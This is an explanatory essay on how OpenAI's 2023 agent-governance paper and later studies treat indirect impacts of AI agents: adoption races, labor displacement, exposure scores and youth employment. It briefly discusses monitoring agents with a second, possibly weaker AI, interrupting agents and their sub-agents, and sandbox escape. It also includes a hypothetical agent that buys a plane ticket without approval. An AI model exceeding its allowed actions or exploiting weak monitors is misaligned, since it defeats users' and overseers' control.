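# Systemic and indirect impacts of AI agents in developers' own guidance

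## How OpenAI's 2023 paper separated direct harm from indirect impacts

An AI agent, or agentic AI system, is an AI system that adapts as it pursues complex goals with limited direct supervision. A chatbot answers a question about chocolate cake with a recipe, while an agent asked to help with the cake can work out the ingredients, find shops that sell them and order them for delivery. Agents are now ordinary commercial products, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 of the most widely used.

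"Agent guidance" here means a document in which an AI developer says how to build, deploy or use agents safely. The term excludes system cards, which report the tests of a particular model, and frontier safety policies, which set a company's rules for its most dangerous capabilities. Some of the problems agent guidance has to cover are obvious, such as an agent misreading an instruction, spending money without permission or falling for a trick. But agents also have collective effects. Once most firms in an industry hand work to agents, much depends on things that no single agent causes: how hard the firms are competing, who loses work, whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology, and how many agents would fail at the same time.

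OpenAI's December 2023 white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), covers direct harm and indirect impacts separately. On pages 7 to 16 it sets out seven practices for keeping individual agents safe, and on pages 16 to 18 it discusses the effects of many agents at once.

OpenAI's 2023 paper offered seven practices to inform an agreement on what the people who train models, the businesses that build on them and the customers who use the results should each do. It had no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability, and it said the practices alone would not fully mitigate the risks of the AI of the day, let alone catastrophic risks from later systems. It also left out the security of agents against hijacking, though it said this would probably be a serious problem.

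### Agenticness and the three parties

Shavit and colleagues drew no line between agents and other AI systems. They defined a property, "agenticness", as how far a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision." It has four components, and a system can score high on one and low on another:

- Goal complexity. A system that answers questions about both programming and law pursues harder goals than one that merely sorts the questions into the two subjects.
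- Environmental complexity. A program that plays any board game expertly copes with more than a program that plays only chess.
- Adaptability. Human customer-service staff can deal with a request that nobody foresaw, and a rule-based phone system can't.
- Independent execution. Under certain conditions a car with level 3 automation drives itself, while an ordinary car needs a driver's hands throughout.

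Agenticness in this sense is unrelated to consciousness or a human-like manner, and Shavit and colleagues assume throughout that people set the goals. They took the word "agentic" from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which also treats agency as a matter of degree but divides it differently. In that paper, agency increases with underspecification (the system gets a goal without instructions for reaching it), directness of impact on the world, goal-directedness and long-term planning. The two lists overlap a good deal, and Shavit and colleagues thought that many or all of their practices would hold under other definitions.

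Three parties shape what an agent does. The model developer trains the AI model. The system deployer builds and runs the larger system around it, including the standing instructions, the connections to tools and the customer's screen. The user starts a particular instance of the agent and gives it goals. A company can hold more than one of these roles, and companies can also share a role. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the model developer because it trained GPT-4. It is also one of two deployers because it runs the infrastructure on which another firm builds the app. The customer who wants a meeting scheduled is the user.

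### The plane ticket to Japan

A hypothetical mishap shows why the roles matter. A user who does not live in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Several parties could have prevented this purchase. The model developer could have built a more reliable model, the deployer could have blocked purchases that lacked the user's explicit approval, and the user could have declined to let a system known for errors make purchases. Even the airline could have required a human's consent to the sale. Each can therefore blame the others. Shavit (2024) retold the story with a California roll and a $2,000 ticket in a talk to OpenAI's forum, *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*. He concluded that when every party could have acted, perhaps none feels responsible, so none has a reason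 to fix the fault.

The ticket is a case of direct harm, meaning harm traceable to the operation of a particular agent. Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one human entity (a person, a company or another legal body) to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, never the AI system alone. They proposed that society first agree on baseline practices for prudent developers, deployers and users. When an agent does harm, accountability would then depend on which party departed from those practices in a way that failed to prevent it. Suppose the baseline required deployers to ask for approval before any large purchase. If the deployer in the cheesecake case had skipped that step, it would be accountable for the ticket. If the deployer had asked and the user had clicked "yes" without reading, the case against the deployer would be much weaker.

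Such a baseline could inform regulation, insurance and other contracts, or a court's view of reasonable care. It gives parties a reason to take precautions, because they know in advance what others expect of them and what consequences they face for neglect.

The seven practices are the authors' first attempt at defining the baseline. The last column of the table gives the number of open questions they listed under each practice.

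| Practice | What it involves | Who would mainly act | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability for the task | Testing whether the agent does the intended job reliably under the conditions it will meet | Deployer or user | 6 |
| Constraining actions and requiring approval | Asking the user before high-stakes steps, and ruling some actions out altogether | Deployer, with the developer and user | 6 |
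| Setting default behaviors | Building in common-sense assumptions, such as that users don't want their money spent, and having the agent ask when goals are unclear | Developer, with the deployer | 3 |
| Legibility | Showing the user the agent's reasoning and a ledger of its actions | Deployer | 6 |
| Automatic monitoring | Running a second AI system that checks the first one's reasoning and actions | Deployer or user | 4 |
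| Attributability | Giving an agent an identifier that leads back to a responsible person, at least in high-stakes dealings | Not settled; third parties could demand it | 2 |
| Interruptibility | Keeping a way to shut the agent down gracefully at any time, along with any sub-agents it has started | Deployer, with the developer, user and data-center operator | 8 |

Every practice ends with a list of open questions, 35 in all, and the introduction to Section 4 adds one more. They are often concrete. For example, how can a deployer test a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running an agent) without risking the escape it is meant to prevent? What would keep users from approving everything by reflex? Should users be held responsible for an action they approved if it had no fallback, that is, no people, procedures or systems to take over when the agent fails or stops? Such questions give readers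 who want to improve on these rough practices specific problems to research.

### Effects that no single party causes

Section 5 of the white paper covers indirect impacts, which "result collectively from the usage of many different AI systems" and from society's reaction to that use. It has four headings. The first is adoption races, in which competition pushes organizations to use agents before checking their reliability. The second, labor displacement and differential adoption rates, covers lost or less secure jobs and the unequal ability of people and firms to gain from agents. The third is shifting offense-defense balances, or changes in the relative cost and effectiveness of attack and defense. The fourth is correlated failures, in which many systems fail at the same time or in the same way.

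Earlier, in Section 3.2, Shavit and colleagues describe agenticness as an "impact multiplier". Many of the broad changes people expect from AI depend on systems that can act without constant supervision, so as systems become more agentic, those changes arrive sooner, more often and more strongly. The section is part of a chapter on benefits, and its examples are mostly hopeful, such as higher productivity and faster science. But the reasoning is not limited to good effects. If agents multiply the effect of AI on output, they presumably multiply its effect on job losses too.

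The look-back scheme is poorly suited to harms that build up across many decisions. Chan and colleagues mention evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. Each rent the software recommends may look unremarkable, and a tenant who asked which party had departed from good practice on a particular lease might find nobody, because the harm comes from the combined effect of many rents. Chan and colleagues therefore wanted attention to the economic incentives and company cultures that shape what developers do, as well as individual accountability. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" concedes much the same in its introduction, which says that a focus on individual harms may not be able to address the indirect impacts.

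For their definition of indirect impacts, Shavit and colleagues cite *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an essay that objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories direct attention to the last link in the causal chain, the person who abused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. But technology can also do harm when it works as intended and nobody abuses it. The essay's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, and according to a prominent but disputed interpretation, this helped bring on the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Their AI examples include labor displacement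 and a shift in cyber operations that favors attackers, both of which Shavit and colleagues took up four years later.

Structural risk, the name that stuck, comes from incentives and interactions among actors rather than from a single accident or misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) later gave a sharper test. Under it, a harm is structural if it arises from the interplay of several people, organizations or AI systems and could not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developer intends) or one system's safety controls. The accountability scheme in the plane ticket example looks for a party whose different conduct would have prevented the harm, and structural harms have no such party.

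The boundary between direct harm and indirect impacts is not always clear. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency brake, fearing that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles. The death was both an accident and a product of competitive pressure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, uses this case to argue that structure is mainly a way of looking at risks, and only loosely a category that some risks belong to and others don't.

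OpenAI's four headings also don't all fit the DeepMind test equally well. If thousands of agents run on one model and a faulty update breaks them all, a single developer could have prevented the damage by testing the update. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that agents can call on, discusses this possibility under mistakes and misalignment and treats structural risks separately. It calls the structural risks of agents "mostly theoretical" so far, but a survey of tools is better suited to showing what agents can do than how their combined use affects a labor market. Given the headings' uneven fit, "indirect impact" is a safer label for the four than "structural risk." It is also more neutral, since some of the effects, such as cheaper access to expertise, would be welcome.

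### The pointers in Section 5

OpenAI's authors wrote that the seven practices they recommended for single agents, in Section 4, may address the indirect impacts "at least in part". They did not work out which practice would help with which effect. They thought full solutions would need strategies beyond the paper's proposals, including industry-wide collaboration, society-wide measures, and perhaps general requirements on the use of certain types of agent. OpenAI also invited research on the indirect effects in its accompanying call for a grant program, *Research into Agentic AI Systems*. The four subsections on indirect impacts contain four suggestions for action.

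The authors say that uneven effects on labor make it more important to take "active policy measures" so that people share broadly in the benefits. The phrase suggests government action, but it does not specify whether that means retraining workers, taxing the gains or something else.

On offense and defense, the paper urges "actors" to watch for security assumptions that no longer hold and to respond quickly, for instance by investing in technologies that favor the defender. This is the most specific of the four actions, but it is also the least clear about who should act, since an "actor" could be a hospital, a software company or a ministry of defense.

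The paper makes two suggestions about correlated failures. The first is to create visibility and monitoring across the whole ecosystem of agents to catch wide-scale problems as they emerge, but the paper doesn't specify who would do the monitoring or who would have to hand over the data. The second names who should act, policymakers and "the AI ecosystem", but leaves them to find ways of making fallbacks robust when many agents fail together.

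None of these pointers is a recommended practice, meaning a stated action with a named party to carry it out. In the cheesecake example, an investigator could ask the deployer for its test results, which either exist or don't. Nobody could check in the same way whether "actors" had paid enough attention to the balance between attack and defense. But the practices in Section 4 also often use "could" and "may", and attributability is hardly more definite than the pointers. The paper suggests an identifier for each agent but doesn't say who must issue it. Shavit was only slightly more specific in his talk, where he called it "probably a system deployer thing."

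*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives no separate pointer for adoption races, which is odd because Section 4 already describes the same pressure. According to that section, automatic monitoring can double the cost of running an agent or raise it even further, and deployers in a competitive market may skimp on monitoring to undercut each other on price.

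## Adoption races: how competition brings unvetted agents into use

A firm can skimp on several checks to keep up with its competitors, including monitoring its agents and the testing it should do before deciding whether an agent is fit for the job. Shavit and colleagues expected both private firms and governments to feel this pressure, because agents can give their users an advantage over rivals who don't use them.

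The argument depends on how agents fail. An agent can succeed at a task on average and still be unreliable in rare but important cases, which a competitor in a hurry may miss or ignore. A short trial can easily miss them. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 tasks, and a firm tries it on 100 tasks before putting it to work. The trial has about a 90% chance of turning up no serious mistakes. If the firm then gives the agent 10,000 tasks a year, it should expect about ten serious mistakes annually. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one during the trial, the firm would need to test the agent on roughly 3,000 tasks.

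The white paper describes a type of agent that writes code quickly but occasionally leaves serious security flaws in it. A software company suspects, but doesn't know, that a competitor has been using such agents without human supervision to build new features. Afraid of losing market share, it does the same and skips the proper checks. Other firms reason the same way, and all of their code becomes vulnerable to serious cyberattacks, even though each firm would have preferred to go slower. Shavit and colleagues add that people may come to rely on agents whose limits they don't understand, even in high-risk fields, and that in the worst case this could be catastrophic.

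A deployer competing on price can also cut monitoring costs by using a smaller AI model to watch the agent. The smaller model may not reliably catch what the larger one does wrong. Customers see the lower price immediately but may not learn that the monitoring is weaker until it misses something.

### A race between two firms

A small game with made-up numbers shows why firms might race even when they would all be better off going slowly. Two software firms share a market, and each can be careful (people review the code its agents write) or fast (nobody does). If both are careful, they earn 5 each. If only one is fast, it wins customers from the other and earns 7, while the careful firm earns 3. If both are fast, they split the market and earn 5 each. But each fast firm also loses an average of L to failures that review would have caught.

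| What one firm earns | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 5 | 3 |
| Firm is fast | 7 − L | 5 − L |
| Firm is fast, with L = 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

When L = 1.5, a firm does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 5.5 instead of 5 against a careful rival, and 3.5 instead of 3 against a fast one. Both firms therefore go fast and get 3.5 each, although they would each get 5 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly but both are worse off when both do so.

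Speed is worth 2 to a firm in either column, so the race stops once L is above 2. The race does the firms the most damage when L is just below 2. For instance, raising L from 1.5 to 1.9 leaves both firms racing and cuts their earnings to 3.1.

Liability can raise L enough to make being careful the better choice. Suppose a fast firm's failures also cost its customers 1 on average. If the customers have no claim against the firm, it ignores their loss and races. If the law makes it compensate them, L rises from 1.5 to 2.5, and going fast earns 4.5 against a careful rival and 2.5 against a fast one, less than being careful in both cases. The white paper's accountability scheme, which would hold a party responsible if it skipped an agreed practice, could work this way. An enforced standard could also make going fast less profitable than being careful. With L at 1.5, a regulator who required human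 review would need an expected fine of more than 0.5, so if inspectors caught one violator in four, the fine itself would have to exceed 2. A promise between the two firms would be weaker, because each would gain 0.5 by breaking it.

These remedies do much less for a firm that has missed the risk than for one that knows the risk and ignores it. Suppose the true L is 2.5, but after a flawless trial both firms believe it is 1. They go fast and end up with 2.5 each, worse than in the ordinary race. Raising the penalty won't help much if a firm thinks the failure will almost never happen. Such a firm needs better tests, or records of what went wrong elsewhere.

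Unlike in the white paper's example, a firm with these payoffs goes fast even when it knows its rival is careful, so suspicion plays no part. Suspicion would matter if a lone fast firm earned 6 instead of 7. At L = 1.5, going fast against a careful rival would then bring only 4.5, so two firms that trusted each other would both stay careful. But a firm that thought its rival was fast would still go fast, because it would get 3.5 instead of 3. Such firms would not need a fine to stay careful, only a credible way to show each other that they review their code. It is hard to say which version is closer to real markets, and the answer probably varies by industry.

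Both versions leave out a lot. They include only the firms' money, so harm to people whose data leaks from badly written software counts only if the law makes a firm pay them. They also assume that speed takes customers from a rival and benefits no one else. If agents made firms productive enough that two fast ones earned 7 each before losses, both would have 5.5 left at L = 1.5, and adopting quickly would be the right choice for them. Finally, the firms choose only once, whereas real competitors can learn from each other's failures and change course.

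### What the evidence shows about vetting and rivals

In OpenAI's sense, an adoption race occurs when firms take up agents quickly and skip checks because of their rivals. There is a fair amount of evidence from 2025 and 2026 on uptake and vetting, but very little on whether rivals influence firms' decisions to skip checks.

The most detailed study follows a single company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months with the help of AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it merges into the main code.)

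Output doubled in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90% of them as AI-written. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

Automated review made up for most of the drop in human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

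This looks a lot like OpenAI's hypothetical software company, except that He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures only capture faults that somebody notices soon. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They would also miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, which is the type of rare failure the race argument is about. The study therefore can't show whether the company was reckless or had sensibly handed routine checks to a machine.

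The target also isn't evidence of a race, because He and colleagues don't attribute it to anything a competitor did. They mention similar policies at other firms. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Managers in all three cases may have had competitors in mind when they pressed their staff to adopt AI, but a mandate alone doesn't establish that.

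The study offers better evidence on how much speed is worth and how long it takes to gain. Output barely changed when the officer announced the goal. It rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and roughly doubled only after nine months of use. After allowing for company-wide trends, He and colleagues put the gain at about 1.5 times, though they consider the exact size uncertain. A firm that has fallen behind can't catch up quickly by ordering its staff to use agents, so it has a reason to start before it has finished testing. But the gains came under unusually good conditions, including unlimited budgets for AI tools, and He and colleagues treat them as an upper bound. Spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. For some firms, the prize in the game may therefore be well below 2.

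Surveys cover many more firms in much less depth, and several suggest that checks have fallen behind adoption. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers say their AI can act on its own. Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) covers research by Optro, a company with an AI governance business. Optro found that nearly 30% of organizations had never tested for agent failures such as loss of control. Although 58% of business leaders believed their controls were keeping pace with adoption, only 18% had active measures to reduce the risks.

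If those last two figures are right, many firms are missing risks rather than knowingly ignoring them. The figures call for some caution, because Optro combined four surveys, so the two percentages may come from different people, and it has a commercial interest in firms worrying about the gap. Its head of AI governance said that better controls would let organizations expand their use of AI "faster and more reliably than the competition." That is a sales argument that appeals to competition, and it is weak evidence of why Optro's respondents adopted agents.

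Even a firm with no competitors can feel pressure to adopt agents. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* reports on a Salesforce and Deloitte survey of 1,050 IT decision-makers at large organizations. The average organization had 12 agents, with 20 projected by 2027, and 42% of respondents were still working out the risks. Techzine argues that doing nothing is no longer an option because employees without suitable tools will open free accounts with public chatbots and may give away trade secrets.

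Other findings suggest that most firms limit what agents can do on their own. Sostav's Russian-language article *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports on a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. Only 10% of organizations let agents make decisions in several business functions without human sign-off. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pogorelec's "over half", since an AI system can act on its own in one narrow job without making decisions across several functions. The executives also ranked security, risk management and regulation above cost and speed when choosing AI products. This is the opposite of what we would expect in a race, although few executives would say in a survey that they put security second.

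Reports of actual delays are somewhat better evidence than stated priorities. IBM and Oxford Economics questioned 1,667 senior executives between April and June 2026. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 48% of them said agents acted across workflows, and 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. Many firms therefore have controls that slow their use of AI, but these figures don't show whether they will keep those controls if a rival moves faster.

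*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 75% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents said they already let some software changes go live without human review if they passed automated tests, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. In an adoption race, this share should rise as firms copy each other. But a 19-point fall in a month is suspiciously large, and a different mix of respondents could explain some of it.

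None of these findings shows that firms skipped checks because of rivals. The 2018 Uber crash is still a clearer example of the mechanism, because the engineers switched off a safeguard for fear of comparison with competitors. Average uptake can't establish whether there is a race, since firms also adopt useful tools quickly without competitive pressure, and a few close competitors could be racing in one industry while most firms wait. Researchers could ask firms whether a competitor's use of agents had led them to shorten their tests. They could also compare vetting in crowded markets with vetting in markets where firms have few rivals.

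### The race to build models

Much of the argument about AI races in 2026 concerned developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete to build the most capable systems. Adoption races instead take place among the banks, hospitals and software firms that use those systems. The incentives are similar, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the same model as the two-firm game.

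A fast race among developers also makes careful adoption harder. Anthropic released three new frontier models during the ten months in which the company that He and colleagues describe doubled its output. An agent may behave differently with each new model, so a careful firm has to repeat its tests or rely on results from a model it no longer uses.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the full text. The signatories wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort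 to develop tools for pacing it, but did not yet call for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,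 2026) outlined legislation for frontier AI that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

Neither the July request nor Amodei's three steps include anything for adopters to do. A hospital that wants to use an agent would not learn how much testing is enough, or how to respond if a competing hospital skips it. It might benefit indirectly, since slower releases would leave more time to test each model. Evaluators' incident reports, if developers published them, could also help firms that underestimate the risk. But an evaluator inside Anthropic can't tell a hospital whether an agent can handle that hospital's records. Slowing the development of new models also would not reduce the incentive to rush existing ones into use.

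Adopters could borrow an idea from Amodei's November essay. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which a developer takes up a responsible practice, new recruits cite it as their reason for joining, and other companies copy it to compete for staff. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. In the two-firm game at L = 1.5, customers could stop the race by moving slightly more than 0.5 of business from a fast firm to a careful one. If they moved 1, a fast firm would earn 4.5 against a careful rival, less than the 5 it could earn by being careful. Against a fast rival, a firm would earn 4 by being careful and 3.5 by being fast.

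*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that the "top" Anthropic sets may itself be far too low. Adopters would face a further difficulty, because their customers can't easily see which firms are careful. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks looks much the same at a careful firm as at a fast one until the mistake happens. Customers would need proof they could check beforehand, such as an independent audit of how each firm tested its agents and who reviews the agents' work.

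## Labor displacement and unequal access to agents

Better testing would make a firm's agents more reliable, but it would not protect the people whose work the agents take over. A reliable agent may even replace more labor than an unreliable one, because fewer people have to check it.

Shavit and colleagues argue that agents make more tasks "routine" enough for AI to assist with or take over, because agents can adapt to unexpected conditions, gather context and adjust to a user's preferences. Older AI systems do some routine work well, but much office work is routine only until something unusual happens. For example, a fixed program can match invoices to orders when every invoice has a correct order number. When the number is missing, someone has to search old emails, ask the supplier and remember how the manager likes disputed sums recorded. An agent can do more of this work than a fixed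 program can.

The effect on workers is uncertain. Shavit and colleagues expected agents to raise productivity and growth, perhaps substantially, but also thought they could displace a large number of workers. Some could lose their jobs to full automation. Others could become easier to replace, and their jobs less secure, because agents made their skills less rare. Agents might also improve education and help people move up into new jobs.

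A small company could get advice from an agent that it could not afford from a specialist, but a large company can pay to run more agents and may own data to train its own. Shavit and colleagues left open which advantage would be bigger. Even similar firms could gain unequally, because agents will become reliable at some jobs before others. People without digital skills, access to the technology or a say in its design might fall behind, although agents could also narrow the gap, as smartphones did for internet access.

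This list has an outcome for almost every possible future, so it is hard to prove wrong. Researchers can most directly test the first step, the claim that more capable systems can do more tasks.

### What an exposure score measures

For that step, the white paper cites *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), with which it shares two authors, Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin. *GPTs are GPTs* estimates how much of the work in American jobs a large language model could speed up. It uses 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of what people do at work. Human annotators and GPT-4 judged whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality.

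A task got one of three labels. E0 means no exposure. E1 means that a language model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, would save the time. E2 means that the model would need extra software, for example to look up current facts or search a company's files. Eloundou and colleagues combined the labels into three scores for each occupation. The human ratings for public relations specialists show how much the extra software matters:

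| Score | What it counts | Public relations specialists |
|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | E1 tasks only | 66.7% |
| β (beta) | E1 tasks plus half of E2 tasks | 80.6% |
| ζ (zeta) | All E1 and E2 tasks | about 94% |

The last figure follows from the other two. Going from α to β adds 13.9 points for half of the E2 tasks, so the other half must add about the same. These percentages would fit a job with 18 equally weighted tasks, of which the model speeds up 12 on its own and five more with extra software, leaving one unexposed.

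Human raters classed 15% of all the tasks in the database as exposed to the model alone and 47% as exposed to the model with added software. GPT-4 classed 14% and 56% as exposed. The added software therefore more than tripled the share of tasks exposed to the same model, which supports the white paper's expectation that agents will reach more tasks than chatbots do.

These scores, however, barely reflect autonomy. If the 18 tasks take equal time and software halves the time for 17 of them, the specialist's total working time falls by about 47%. If an agent instead does those 17 tasks by itself and the specialist only checks the results, which takes a tenth of the original time, total working time falls by 85%. ζ is 94% in both cases because the same 17 tasks meet the 50% threshold. The score can show that a job is exposed to AI, but not whether AI would assist the specialist or nearly replace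 them.

A high score also doesn't mean that jobs will disappear. If public relations work takes 47% less time and becomes cheaper, clients may buy more of it. Employment in the occupation would hold steady if they bought about 89% more. In the version with the autonomous agent, they would have to buy nearly seven times as much, so autonomy makes job losses more likely even though the score doesn't change. Whether demand could grow that much depends on the occupation, and the rubric doesn't measure demand.

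Eloundou and colleagues said that their measure of exposure doesn't separate helping workers from displacing them. They also listed reasons why firms might not use AI for an exposed task, such as cost, regulation and lack of trust in the output. The ratings are rough. Human annotators labeled 15 occupations as fully exposed, while GPT-4 labeled 86. The annotators knew language models well but mostly didn't work in the occupations they were judging, and a list of tasks may leave out unwritten skills that a job requires.

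### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, to examine what has happened to employment in the exposed occupations. It sorted occupations into fifths by their β scores and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

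The study found no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed group at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if the group had kept pace. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

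The gap came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in these jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at replacing the codified knowledge people learn in formal education than the tacit knowledge they pick up through experience.

The Anthropic Economic Index provides some support for this idea. It matches people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to O\*NET tasks and classifies each use as automating the work or helping a person do it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where Claude mostly automated tasks, but there was no similar decline where it mostly helped people do them. Among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher where people used Claude more for help. However, the index covers only Claude, and the pattern for this kind of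 use was mixed in its releases from September 2025 to April 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their checks show why. The next table compares employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. Each row adjusts for a different feature of the occupations. The estimates use firms with records going back to 2018.

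| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the result is compatible with no gap. This is hard to interpret, because the job market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may mainly replace what people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The gap was also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

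### The case for remote work

The main rival explanation is that remote work made junior staff less attractive to hire. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Jobs that people can do from home also tend to be more exposed to AI (rank correlation 0.77), so a study that looks only at AI exposure may be measuring the effect of remote work.

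When Lambert and Schindler tested exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either was associated with a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Their model of hiring shows how remote work could do this. A firm hires a junior partly for current output and partly for the chance of ending up with a trained senior. In slightly simplified notation, the junior's value to the firm is

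V_J = (m − w + λV_S) / (r + λ + δ)

Here m is the value of a junior's output minus the value of the senior time they use, w is the wage, λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, V_S is the value of a senior, r is the discount rate, and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. If a senior is worth 100 and m equals w, a junior is worth 50 when λ is 20% a year, r is 5% and δ is 15%. If remote work slows learning so that λ falls to 10%, the junior is worth 33. Remote work can also lower m by making supervision take more senior time.

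AI could have the same effect by doing some of a junior's tasks, which would lower m. In this example, a drop in m of about 6.7 would also cut the junior's value to 33. Firms would hire fewer juniors in both cases, so researchers can't identify the cause from hiring figures alone.

Other evidence also points to remote work as a cause of unemployment among young college graduates. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), a New York Fed analysis, attributes 64% of the recent rise to remote work. The economist David Deming notes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release.

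But Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, and the gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people employed at US firms up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires in four countries up to 2025. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI on the labor market. Remote work also fits the decline's early start better than its continued growth in 2026.

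Figures on recent graduates in general don't settle the matter. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed figures that put recent graduates' unemployment rate at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Yet employers' hiring plans for the class of 2026 improved from a 2.4% cut in the fall to a 5.6% increase in the spring. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be driving graduate unemployment, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. That is a reasonable argument against AI as the only cause, but the two groups could be struggling for different reasons.

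Employers' accounts suggest a modest effect so far. NACE, an association that surveys employers about graduate hiring, reports in *The impact of AI on the early career labor market* that just over a quarter of employers said AI had reduced the need for tasks that entry-level workers used to do. Slightly more than half had discussed using AI as a substitute for some of those tasks.

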